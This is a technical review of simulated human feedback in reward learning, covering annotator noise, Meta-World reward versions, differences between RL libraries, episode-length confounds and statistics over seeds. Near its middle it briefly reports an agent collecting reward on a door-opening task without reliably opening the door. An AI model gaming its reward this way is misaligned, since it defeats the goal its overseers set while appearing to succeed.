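Metz and colleagues wanted to make all six types unreliable to a comparable degree. Instead of inventing a separate error for each, they mostly added random error to the underlying rewards and let it carry through to the feedback. A single noise level sets the size of the error:

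- For ratings, the program draws a new score from a bell curve centred on the original, with a standard deviation of the noise level times ten. It cuts off the curve at 1 and 10.
- For comparisons, corrections and descriptive preferences, it adds error to the values behind each pair and reverses the label if their order changes.
- For descriptions, it adds error in proportion to the range of the clusters' rewards.
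- For demonstrations, it adds error to the recorded states and actions, in proportion to their standard deviations.

Reversing labels in this way mostly affects close pairs, as SimTeacher's noisy choice does, whereas SimTeacher's slips affect obvious pairs just as often. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate human error by concentrating errors on close pairs, since people also misclick or misunderstand the task. They also call their treatment of demonstrations simplistic. It alters recordings instead of letting a worse policy act, so the robot may be unable to perform the altered sequence.

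The same noise level probably does not make each type of feedback equally unreliable. The range of a large dataset is usually several times its standard deviation, so noise scaled to the range is larger than noise scaled to the standard deviation. Demonstrations may therefore receive milder noise than descriptions at the same noise level.

The notation is also easy to misread. Metz and colleagues use β for the noise level, but in most of this literature, including their own Bradley–Terry formula, β is the rationality coefficient, and a higher value means less noise. Baur and colleagues, also in the table, apply β to different quantities.

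| Use of β | What it multiplies | Perfect annotator | Very unreliable annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, comparisons | Return of each segment | Infinity | 0 (random) |
| Metz and colleagues, Bradley–Terry formula | Return of each segment | Infinity | 0 (random) |
| Metz and colleagues, noise scheme | Size of the random error | 0 | 3.0 (severe) |
| Baur and colleagues, comparisons | Average reward per step | Infinity | 0 (random) |
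| Baur and colleagues, demonstrations | Q-value of each action | Infinity | 0 (random) |

A researcher who copied "β = 0" from one paper into another's code could turn a perfect annotator into a random one, because β can mean either the size of the annotator's errors or the annotator's rationality coefficient. For small errors in comparisons, the two meanings are roughly reciprocal. Adding normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to both returns produces choices similar to those produced by a rationality coefficient of 1.28/σ. If σ is 10 and the true returns differ by 10, the annotator picks the better segment 76% of the time with the added error and 78% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

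Cutting off the bell curve removes the largest errors, so the same noise level disturbs the feedback less. From a brief analysis of part of their data, Metz and colleagues estimate that the truncated curve needs about four times the standard deviation of an ordinary one to disturb the feedback equally. By that estimate, repeating the experiment with ordinary noise would require dividing the published noise levels by about four.

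A single conversion factor can only be approximate, because truncation limits how much the noisy ratings can spread. For a true rating of 5, their standard deviation is about 2.5 at a noise level of 0.5 and 2.6 at 3.0. Ratings at the ends of the scale also drift towards the middle. At a noise level of 0.5, true ratings of 1 and 10 become 4.4 and 6.6 on average. At 3.0, both average about 5.5, so the ratings carry almost no information.

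The published formula for ratings is another obstacle. Taken literally, the version in the main text adds between 1 and 10 to every rating, which would push most scores off the scale. The appendix describes the curve as centred on the original score, which is presumably the intended version.

### What the noise did to each type

Metz and colleagues measured how noise affected the reward models and the agents. As noise increased, the predictions of most reward models matched the ground-truth reward less closely. Models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Models trained on demonstrations changed little, but they had matched the ground truth poorly from the start.

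Noise often harmed the agents less than the reward models. Descriptions were again the most robust. Noise had a large effect on them in only one of the six MuJoCo environments, the swimming robot, where it improved performance. Moderate noise also sometimes helped agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it acts like label smoothing by making the reward model less confident about close pairs. Agents controlling the hopping and cheetah-like robots tolerated noise better than those controlling the swimmer.

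These results rest on three seeds per noise level, so small improvements may be chance. Descriptions may also be robust to noise partly because of their design. Each noisy value refers to one point, and a network fitted to 10,000 of them can average out errors among neighbouring points. With ratings, the network must first infer which of up to 50 steps earned the score. A person would probably give fewer descriptions, and the errors would not be independent, since someone who misunderstands a task is likely to misjudge many similar situations in the same way.

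### Training with the wrong idea of the annotator

In those experiments, the feedback became noisier but the training method stayed the same. Baur and colleagues tested the mismatch more directly by giving their model false information about the annotator. They generated feedback with one set of parameters and trained with another:

- For comparisons, the true β was 0.01, but the model assumed 5. If one segment earned 1 more per step, the annotator preferred it just over 50% of the time, while the model expected 99%.
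- For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1, but the model assumed 10. The demonstrator was close to random, and the model treated it as close to perfect.
- For ratings, the program added an error with a standard deviation of 2 to each segment's value before scoring it, and the model assumed there was no such error.
- For stops, the supervisor was 20 times more patient than the model assumed.

The table gives the share of normal performance that remained in three small grid worlds, averaged over ten runs. "Alone" means a model trained only on the corrupted feedback type, and "combined" means one trained on all four types.

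| Corrupted type | Cliff, alone | Cliff, combined | Sparse, alone | Sparse, combined | Trap, alone | Trap, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Ratings | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| All four | n/a | 0.43 | n/a | 0.50 | n/a | 0.56 |

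The combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong. Corrupting the demonstrations cut performance to 0.38 in the cliff world and 0.50 in the sparse-reward world, about as low as corrupting all the feedback did. The drop was smaller in the trap world, to 0.77.

Demonstrations did this damage even though each dataset contained only one, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A likely explanation is that the training objective averages within each feedback type, so the one demonstration counted as much as all 64 comparisons. The model also assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, so each random action counted as strong evidence about the reward. Assuming a lower β would have limited the harm, but a researcher working with real people would have to know that the demonstrator was unreliable before choosing one.

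Small differences in the table mean little. In the sparse-reward world, nine complete successes and one complete failure would produce exactly a score of 90 with a standard error of 10, so 0.90 and 1.00 may differ by a single run. The results also don't show why the combined model still worked despite the corrupted feedback. Baur and colleagues tested single types, pairs and all four types, but no sets of three, so it is unclear whether the corrupted feedback still contributed anything or the three sound types were enough.

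### Imperfect experts and perfect judges

Even without added noise, the feedback types in these simulations are not equally accurate, which Metz and colleagues regard as the biggest limitation of their method. Ratings, comparisons and descriptions are correct by definition because they come from the ground-truth reward. Demonstrations and corrections come from trained policies, which may be far from optimal, and no optimal policy was available in any of the environments.

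The experts also varied in quality. The four experts' returns ranged from 5,095 to 5,550 for the cheetah-like robot and from 3,717 to 5,860 for the two-legged walker, where the weakest expert's return was 63% of the strongest's. Even a good expert sometimes started from a position where the original agent was already failing, and it could only partly recover.

Taking the best of four attempts reduces the problem, and because a correction must beat the original, every noise-free correction has a higher return over the segment. But the program scores an attempt only on what happens within the segment, so a robot that lunges forward and is about to fall could score higher than one that keeps a steady pace. A poor result for demonstrations could therefore reflect a weak expert rather than the feedback type itself. This matters for any ranking of the types, even one based on noise-free feedback.

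### Judging by regret instead of return

One response is to make ratings and comparisons depend on the experts too. Metz and colleagues explored this with a measure they call the optimality gap:

gap = V(start) − [discounted rewards in the segment + γ^H · V(end)]

V is the return an expert expects from a state, and H is the length of the segment. Suppose the expert expects a return of 10 from the start of a segment. The agent collects 3 and finishes in a state from which the expert expects 5. Without discounting, the gap is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2, so the agent's choices reduced the expected return by 2. Segments with smaller gaps get higher ratings. If the expert is optimal and the task has a fixed length, the gap equals the expected regret.

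With this measure, every feedback type would depend on the same experts, which addresses the objection that only some types have a perfect source. The lunging robot would also score lower, because the value of its final state is low. However, the measure makes the types more equal by making ratings less accurate. If the experts misunderstand part of the task, all the feedback will contain related errors, and combining types will do less to correct them. Metz and colleagues found that individual experts sometimes overestimated or underestimated returns, so they averaged four experts' estimates.

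In the MuJoCo environments, the change made little difference. An expert expects nearly the same future return from most states unless the robot is about to fail, so the two values almost cancel out and the gap is close to the negative of the return. Metz and colleagues used returns for their main experiments. They thought the gap was more promising in environments with rare rewards, such as Atari games, where most segments earn nothing whether the play is good or bad.

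Their paper still contains traces of the regret-based version. The pseudocode for ratings calculates the experts' values but never uses them. According to one passage, descriptions average the optimality gaps, but the pseudocode averages rewards. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to work out which version produced the results.

There is also a theoretical case for regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best policies, while comparisons based on return may not be. For example, an annotator might compare a safe option worth 0 with a gamble that has equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. An error-free annotator who judges by return prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is a good choice only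 if the prize is above 10, which can't be determined from these answers. An error-free annotator who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, regardless of how the gamble turns out.

One objection to the regret formula is that people often can't recognise the best behaviour, so they can't judge how far a segment falls short of it. To test this, the researchers behind the proof designed a delivery game in which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most squares. They taught players the rewards as sums of money and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret formula predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the return formula and 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically assigned probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, to the answer the person gave.

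The advantage is small and comes from one simple game whose players had learned the reward function beforehand, but it did carry over to the agents. When the researchers split the data into small training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With larger sets, both formulas did so every time. This is evidence that people consider where a segment leads as well as the reward within it. All six versions of SimTeacher ignore where a segment leads, so a method could do well with all of them and still misinterpret people's feedback.

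## How much do environment versions and reinforcement-learning code change the results?

A simulated annotator gets its answers from the environment's built-in reward, so changing that reward changes both the feedback and the final score. Lee and colleagues and Metz and colleagues both used tasks from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens doors and moves objects. Meta-World's developers changed the built-in reward without renaming the benchmark. The code that trains the agent can also have a large effect on the results, even when two programs implement the same algorithm with the same settings.

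### Two reward functions under one name

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) traced the history of the rewards in *Meta-World+*. The original rewards, now called V1, all came from one formula for picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The formula led the arm through fixed steps: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, lift, carry and lower. For other tasks, the developers removed the steps that did not apply. On some tasks, agents that optimised the resulting reward never reached a high success rate.

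The developers later overwrote these rewards with a new set, V2. Most tasks got their own formula, which combines conditions such as the gripper being close to the object. Each condition contributes a value of up to 1, reached when the condition holds, and the formula multiplies the combined value by 10. With V2, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps.

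The two sets of rewards have very different scales. In the pick-and-place task, V1 rewards range from slightly below 0 to about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards range from 0 to 10. This would change simulated feedback. If an annotator with a β of 1 compares two 25-step segments whose V2 rewards differ by 0.1 per step, the returns differ by 2.5 and the annotator picks the better segment 92% of the time. If the per-step difference were 120 times as large, matching the ratio of the maximum rewards, the returns would differ by 300, and an annotator meant to be noisy would almost never be wrong. The same scaling would multiply the loss for descriptions by 14,400, because Metz and colleagues fit them to raw rewards by squared error.

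The V1 reward function also recorded when the gripper had closed on the object, and from then on rewarded the arm for keeping the gripper closed. The same state and action could therefore get different rewards depending on what had happened earlier, so a reward model that takes one state and action at a time as input can't reproduce the V1 reward exactly. The developers designed the V2 reward to depend only on the current state and action.

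### A ranking that depended on the version

Some researchers noticed the switch early. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021), in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, explained that their baselines scored differently from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had since rewritten many of the rewards. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training settings designed for the old version, without success. They also noted that each observation in the new version contains three times as many numbers.

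Other researchers kept copying scores from earlier papers into their tables. McLean and colleagues examined one such table, published by Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo in 2024, which compares methods for training one network on many tasks. The scores for Soft Modularization came from V1, while those for PaCo and the new method, MOORE, came from V2. McLean and colleagues reran all three methods on both sets of rewards, with ten seeds each. The table gives success rates in percent on sets of 10 and 50 tasks.

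| Number of tasks | Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| 10 | PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| 10 | MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| 50 | Soft Modularization | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| 50 | PaCo | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| 50 | MOORE | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Of the published ten-task scores for Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, Soft Modularization's was the lowest, 17 points behind MOORE's. When all three methods used V2 rewards, Soft Modularization came first by a small margin, and with V1 rewards it led by ten points. Changing the rewards shifted PaCo's score by 47 points, far more than any difference between the published scores.

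The result for 50 tasks is less certain. MOORE's published 12-point lead over Soft Modularization disappears in the table above, but an appendix by McLean and colleagues gives MOORE's score with V2 rewards as 72.0 instead of 65.3. If 72.0 is right, about half the lead remains.

Reward scale probably explains much of the effect. These methods train a network to predict Q-values, and V1 rewards vary much more in size from task to task than V2 rewards. McLean and colleagues measured far larger prediction errors with V1. Of two methods that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, MAML performed about equally well with both sets of rewards, while RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its network receives the raw reward as an input. A single correction therefore can't convert V1 scores to V2 scores.

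### Keeping the old rewards available

McLean and colleagues' new release offers the existing V1 and V2 rewards as options instead of adding a third set, so a researcher can choose the set that an earlier paper used. In their own reruns, which are a good test of the V1 option, Soft Modularization came within half a point of its published scores on both task sets.

Some old results may still be impossible to reproduce. PCGrad, a method that resolves conflicts between the training updates for different tasks, had published scores of 90 and 70. McLean and colleagues got 70.5 and 45.8 with V1 rewards, close to what another team had found. McLean's group suspects that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists. Choosing V1 rewards also may not restore everything else about the old environments, such as the smaller set of observations that Caccia and colleagues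 described. For the original Meta-World paper, the Farama Foundation's *Installation* page specifies one exact revision of the code to install.

The version numbers can also be misleading. In the new release, task names end in "v3", as in "reach-v3", but users still choose between the V1 and V2 rewards. A paper that gives only the task name would not specify which reward was used.

### Which version did the feedback studies use?

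Lee and colleagues share only one task with Metz and colleagues, sweeping an object into a hole. Metz and colleagues call it "sweep-into-v2", which suggests the V2 rewards. Lee and colleagues give no version in their paper, and the installation instructions for their code fetch whatever version of Meta-World is newest on the day. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues described the rewritten rewards as part of the current version in 2021, the year of both papers, so Lee and colleagues probably used V2 as well.

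Even if the rewards match, the scores don't, because one team reports success rates and the other reports returns. Two people who follow the installation instructions a year apart may also run different experiments. Lee and colleagues avoided this risk for their walking robots by including their own copy of the DeepMind Control Suite. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) instead warn users of the code for *Contrastive Preference Learning*, a method that learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning, that they must install the correct version of Meta-World.

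### Five versions of one algorithm

Researchers often treat different programs for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as interchangeable. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that did so. They then tested the assumption with differential testing, a software-engineering method that gives two programs the same input and checks whether their outputs agree. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, because a disagreement shows that the programs differ.

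The same program gives different scores with different random seeds, so Hundal and colleagues compared the distributions of scores over many runs. They took PPO from five libraries: Baselines (which contains the original program), Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They used matching settings and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 agents. They rescaled each agent's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant the score of a professional human tester.

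Half the agents beat the human with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, but fewer than 15% did with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository. The algorithm itself may therefore have been sound, but any researcher who followed the example would have had the same problem. Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause of RLlib's low scores.

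The three stronger libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the code, removed one difference at a time and trained the agents again:

- *Episode length.* Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL ended each episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. Baselines used an older environment library that allowed longer episodes. With the same limit for all three, the differences in three games disappeared.
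- *Gradient clipping.* The libraries used different functions to limit the size of each training update. Switching off the limit everywhere left the differences in place.
- *Gradient averaging.* Baselines averaged its updates over several processes. Switching this off made no difference either.

In the game Atlantis, the average score with Baselines fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million under the common limit, close to the 0.88 million for Stable-Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. The discrepancy came from a default setting in the environment library, not from PPO. Reading the code alone would not have shown which of the three differences mattered.

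Six games still differed after this fix. Developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL then found two more inconsistencies that might explain these differences, one in the handling of time limits and one in another limit on training updates. Chance may also explain some of them. With 56 games and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about three would appear to differ even if the programs were identical. Under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of games, four of the original nine differences remain, and only one, in Chopper Command, remains under the common time limit. In that game, agents trained with Baselines scored about 900, while those trained with the other programs scored 5,500 to 6,100.

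The evidence is therefore strong for a large gap between the two groups of libraries, but weaker for many small differences among the best three.

Libraries can behave differently even when their settings match by name. In an earlier trial with the algorithm DQN, Hundal and colleagues found that Stable-Baselines3 and Google's Dopamine both gradually reduce the agent's share of random actions, but Stable-Baselines3 starts at once and Dopamine starts much later. At the start of a game, one library also fills in missing video frames by repeating a frame, while the other uses zeros.

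### When a change of code changes the conclusion

Different scores would matter less if the same option always scored best. To check whether it does, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which recommended settings for the algorithm DDPG based on experiments with the cheetah-like robot. They used the DDPG program from Stable-Baselines3 instead of the original study's and trained five agents for each setting.

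| Setting tested | 2017 finding | Finding with the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units beat both smaller networks | Layers of 400 and 300 units are no better than two layers of 100; both beat layers of 100, 50 and 25 |
| Reward scale | Leaving rewards unscaled is best | No scale is better than another |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but in both cases a clear win became a tie rather than a win for another option. Five agents in one environment may be too few to detect a modest advantage. The team compared its new runs with the published curves instead of rerunning the old program, so other software changes since 2017 could also have contributed. The experiment shows that a recommendation may not carry over to another setup, but not that the DDPG code caused the whole change.

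The same problem affects comparisons between methods that learn from feedback. Lee and colleagues built PEBBLE on a public implementation of SAC and PrefPPO on a public implementation of PPO. PEBBLE's better results could come from its way of learning from comparisons, from SAC itself, or from the SAC implementation. On the walking tasks, Lee and colleagues divided each return by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, which removes some of the influence of the algorithm and its code. They did not correct the scores this way on the robot-arm tasks, where PEBBLE had its largest advantage.

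Metz and colleagues trained agents on all six feedback types with the same libraries, so software differences are less of a problem for their comparison of types. But shared code can still suit one type better than another, for example if it handles large rewards badly and one type's reward model predicts larger rewards than the rest.

### How the end of an episode reveals the task

In some environments, an episode ends early when the agent fails, such as when a walking robot falls over. This gives the agent information about the task that did not come from feedback. An agent that receives any positive reward at every step, even a meaningless one, will collect more reward by staying upright.

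Comparisons make this problem hard to see. Adding 0.1 to the learned reward at every step raises the return of every 50-step segment by 5. The Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in return, so researchers can't tell from the training data whether the extra 0.1 should be there.

Adding a constant reward at every step can change the agent's behaviour when episodes vary in length. Suppose one policy makes the robot stand still for 1,000 steps and earn nothing, while another makes it run, earn 1 per step and fall after 80 steps, which ends the episode with a return of 80. With an extra 0.1 per step, the standing policy earns 100 and the running policy 88, so training without discounting now favours standing still. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, both policies would gain 100 and running would stay ahead.

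A negative constant can instead make it worthwhile for the agent to fall quickly. Rescaling learned rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because an agent that behaves worse than average then receives negative rewards and can limit them by ending the episode.

The type of feedback can affect this constant. Ratings from 1 to 10 imply positive average rewards, so the reward model tends to reward the agent for surviving. Comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine the constant. An agent trained on ratings might therefore do better in a walking task because of the rating scale, even if the ratings were no more informative about walking than comparisons.

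Demonstrations could have an even stronger effect in the setup that Metz and colleagues used, which treats each demonstration as preferred to a segment of random behaviour. A robot that moves at random may fall after ten steps, ending its segment, while the demonstration lasts for 50 steps. A reward model that had learned only to give every step a reward of 0.1 would assign the demonstration a return of 5 and the random segment a return of 1. It would then give the correct preference a probability of 98% without having learned anything about how to walk.

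Metz and colleagues found that agents in the humanoid environment came close to the expert's performance even though their learned rewards correlated less well with the ground truth than in other MuJoCo environments, particularly when learned from demonstrations. This surprising result may be partly because episodes in the standard version end when the humanoid falls, so an agent could perform fairly well with a reward for staying upright. Training an agent on a constant reward of 1 per step would be a simple control. If that agent performed nearly as well, the reward model would account for little of the performance.

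### Environments with a fixed length

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to avoid episodes of varying length because these have confounded earlier evaluations. Their paper, *IMITATION*, describes a library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons. They tested the library on the seals suite, a set of environments for algorithms that have to learn what the task is.

The seals suite includes modified versions of five walking and swimming robots. Episodes continue after a robot falls, so success can't be inferred from an episode's length. Only the hopper, the four-legged "ant" and the two-legged walker needed this change, because episodes with the cheetah and the swimmer never end early. The modified versions also always include the robot's position in what the agent observes. This could help a reward model recognise progress, since these robots earn reward by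 moving forward.

When episodes have a fixed length, a fallen robot may spend most of one on the ground, which wastes computing time and fills the training data with uninformative segments. Fixing the length also changes the task, so scores from seals and from the standard environments are not comparable. If a simulated supervisor's stop ends the episode, episode lengths vary again and the original problem returns, so the program should record the stop and let the episode continue.

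Early endings can also be a legitimate part of a task. A delivery robot that breaks down loses the rest of its working day, and a policy should account for that. For such tasks, researchers could keep the early ending but also report the constant-reward control.

### Three versions of the walking robots

The standard walking robots run on the physics simulator MuJoCo, and their names include version numbers. Gleave and colleagues built the seals robots on version 3, while Metz and colleagues used version 5. Two papers that both name "Hopper" may therefore have used different environments.

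Published scores aren't enough to tell how much the environment version matters. For the cheetah, the expert policy that Gleave and colleagues used averaged a return of 3,465, while all four of Metz and colleagues' experts scored above 5,000, but better training could account for the whole gap. To measure the effect of the version, a researcher would need to read the release notes for versions 4 and 5, run one saved policy in all three versions, and then train new agents in each with identical code. If the observations had changed between versions, the saved policy might not run, and the researcher could only compare newly trained agents.

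Custom changes to environments also make it hard to explain differences in results. Gleave and colleagues tested AIRL, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations, on the seals version of the ant. Its average return was −110, compared with −356 for random behaviour and 2,408 for the expert. The original AIRL paper reported good results, but with a custom ant. The failure could come from the new code, the different robot or AIRL itself.

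### What a fixed suite can and cannot settle

Environment names alone do not define a benchmark. The suite also has to fix the exact revision of the environment code and the physics simulator, the reward function, the contents of the observations, the rule for ending an episode and the time limit. It should set these explicitly, because the Atari results show that a default can differ between two libraries without anyone noticing.

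The suite's maintainers could also support differential testing of environments by publishing a few saved policies with their expected returns. A researcher would run these policies after installation, which would take minutes, and an unexpected score would reveal a mismatch before any training began.

Testing on too few environments can also hide differences. Hundal and colleagues calculate that the small sets of Atari games recommended as substitutes for the full collection would have missed the differences in six of their nine games. But larger suites take longer to run. On a powerful graphics card, McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours for an experiment on 10 Meta-World tasks and 25 hours for one on 50 tasks. They urge researchers to rerun earlier methods instead of copying published scores. At 25 hours per run, rerunning three methods with ten seeds each would take 750 hours. Copying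 scores would be safer with a fixed suite, but only if the training code were fixed too.

Version control cannot fix a reward function that measures the wrong thing. In experiments on six Meta-World tasks, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that its method got the highest return on a door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate. The agent had found a way to collect reward without reliably opening the door. A simulated annotator that judged segments by that reward would prefer the exploit, and a reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would train the agent to repeat it. Reporting success rates alongside returns would expose the problem, but fixing it would require a better reward function.

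## Can scores from different papers be put on one scale?

A return means little outside its own environment. In the tests of the imitation library by Gleave and colleagues, the expert for the swimming robot earned a return of 298, while the expert for the hopping robot earned 2,631. Researchers therefore normalise returns against reference policies. Normalised scores still depend on the formula, the reference policy, the number of runs and the amount of feedback, so they may not be comparable across papers.

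### Two formulas

Lee and colleagues divide the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward:

normalised return = agent / agent trained on the ground-truth reward

Yuan and colleagues and Baur and colleagues measure how far the agent has moved from random behaviour towards an expert:

normalised return = 100 × (agent − random) / (expert − random)

For the four-legged ant in the imitation tests, random behaviour earned −356 and the expert earned 2,408. If both formulas use that expert, an agent that earns 1,000 scores 1,000 / 2,408 = 0.42 under the first and, leaving out the factor of 100, 1,356 / 2,764 = 0.49 under the second. The formulas give the expert the same score and differ most for weak agents, with random behaviour scoring −0.15 under the first and 0 under the second.

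The first formula also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the environment's designers add 1 to the reward at every step of a fixed 1,000-step episode, the best behaviour stays the same, but the agent's score under this formula rises from 0.42 to 0.59. The second formula still gives 0.49, because the extra 1,000 cancels out.

Dividing a score by that of an agent trained on the true reward partly corrects for the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't work when that agent fails at the task. Yuan and colleagues trained CQL, an offline algorithm, on a task in which a robot hand uses a hammer. On their 0-to-100 scale, it scored 0.26 with the true reward and 118 with a reward learned from crowd workers' comparisons. Dividing the second score by the first gives about 450. Another algorithm scored 129 with the true reward, so the reward itself did not cause CQL's low score.

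### Weak experts and lucky experts

A weaker expert raises every positive score. If the ant expert had earned 2,000 instead of 2,408, the same agent would score 0.50 under the first formula and 0.58 under the second.

The expert's return also varies by chance. Metz and colleagues trained five experts for the two-legged walker with the same settings but different seeds, and the experts' returns ranged from 3,098 to 5,860. An agent's return of 3,000 would give a score of 0.97 if divided by the weakest expert's return and 0.51 if divided by the strongest's, so a paper that trains a single expert could report either score.

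Scores above 100 indicate that the reference was not the best possible policy. Baur and colleagues report a score of 115.7 on a spacecraft-landing task for agents trained on demonstrations. They tuned the reinforcement-learning algorithm's settings along with the reward model on this task, so better tuning may explain part of the excess.

A reader can convert between the formulas if a paper gives raw returns and both reference scores, but no conversion can correct for when the scores were measured. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that some papers reported the best score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. In published results on 26 Atari games, a method called CURL scored higher than one called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER did far better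 than CURL.

Success rates don't require reference policies, which is one reason to use them for robot-arm tasks, but they discard information. Two agents that both press the button get the same score even if one takes twice as long. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared pairs of systems on the same tasks, mostly text games, office work and programming. About 75% of the comparisons were ties when only success counted, and about 35% were ties when the measure also included how quickly each system made progress.

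### The same runs, reported five ways

Papers differ in how many times they repeat an experiment and in how they describe the variation.

| Study | Runs per main result | Measure of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | Standard deviation |
| Metz and colleagues | 5 | Lowest and highest run |
| Gleave and colleagues | 5 | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | Interquartile mean with a 95% bootstrap interval |
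| Baur and colleagues | 10 | Standard error, in some tables |

Suppose five runs score 40, 55, 60, 65 and 80. The mean is 60, but different papers could report the spread as a range of 40 to 80, a standard deviation of ± 15, a standard error of ± 7 or a confidence interval of ± 18. With more runs, the range tends to widen, the standard deviation stabilizes, and the standard error shrinks.

Papers also differ in what they repeat from run to run. Metz and colleagues generated a new feedback dataset for each of their five runs, so their range includes variation in which segments the annotator judged. Yuan and colleagues collected labels once and repeated only the training, so their standard deviation leaves out how much the result would change with different crowd workers.

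To calculate the interquartile mean, researchers pool the scores of the runs from all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters and average the rest. For the scores 0, 10, 40, 60, 62, 70, 78 and 400, the ordinary mean is 90, mostly because of the 400. The interquartile mean is the average of 40, 60, 62 and 70, which is 58. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because a few outlying tasks can dominate the ordinary mean, while the median stays the same even if nearly half the tasks score zero.

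The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, so a method that collapses in two runs out of ten can score the same as one that never collapses. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

The stratified bootstrap estimates how much a summary score would change with new runs. A program draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. "Stratified" means the program draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs. Lee and colleagues calculated a separate interval for each task, so stratifying makes no difference, and each interval is based on ten scores.

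### What a few seeds can establish

With three runs of one task, the bootstrap's "95% interval" is just the range from the lowest run to the highest. This is because the bootstrap draws the lowest score three times in a row with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% the interval leaves out at each end. The range misses the method's true median when all three runs land on the same side of it, which happens 25% of the time. With five runs this happens only 6% of the time, so the lowest and highest runs in Metz and colleagues' charts work fairly well as an interval for the median.

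If two equally good methods are each run with three random seeds, every run of one will beat every run of the other 10% of the time. With five seeds each, this happens 0.8% of the time. Five seeds can therefore establish a large difference between two methods chosen in advance, if their scores don't overlap. But comparing six feedback types in pairs across ten environments takes 150 comparisons, and about one of them would show such a separation by chance.

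Detecting small differences between methods takes many more runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on the 26 Atari games and then drew small samples from the results. Median scores became reliable only with 50 to 100 runs, while interquartile means needed fewer. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs.

Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores to pool, so these findings may be too optimistic for a single environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows an example of one algorithm on one small navigation task, where several intervals based on ten runs missed the true mean. Accurate bootstrap intervals took about 20 runs, and an accurate average took 30.

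Extra runs take far longer in some environments than in others. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 days of graphics-card time. A grid-world run by Baur and colleagues takes about two minutes, so 30 would take an hour.

### Scoring the reward model directly

Policy performance depends on both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it can be a misleading measure of the reward model alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward model can get a low score because the algorithm failed to optimise it, and a bad one can get a high score by luck. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C but the model has learned the order A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears only when A is out of reach.

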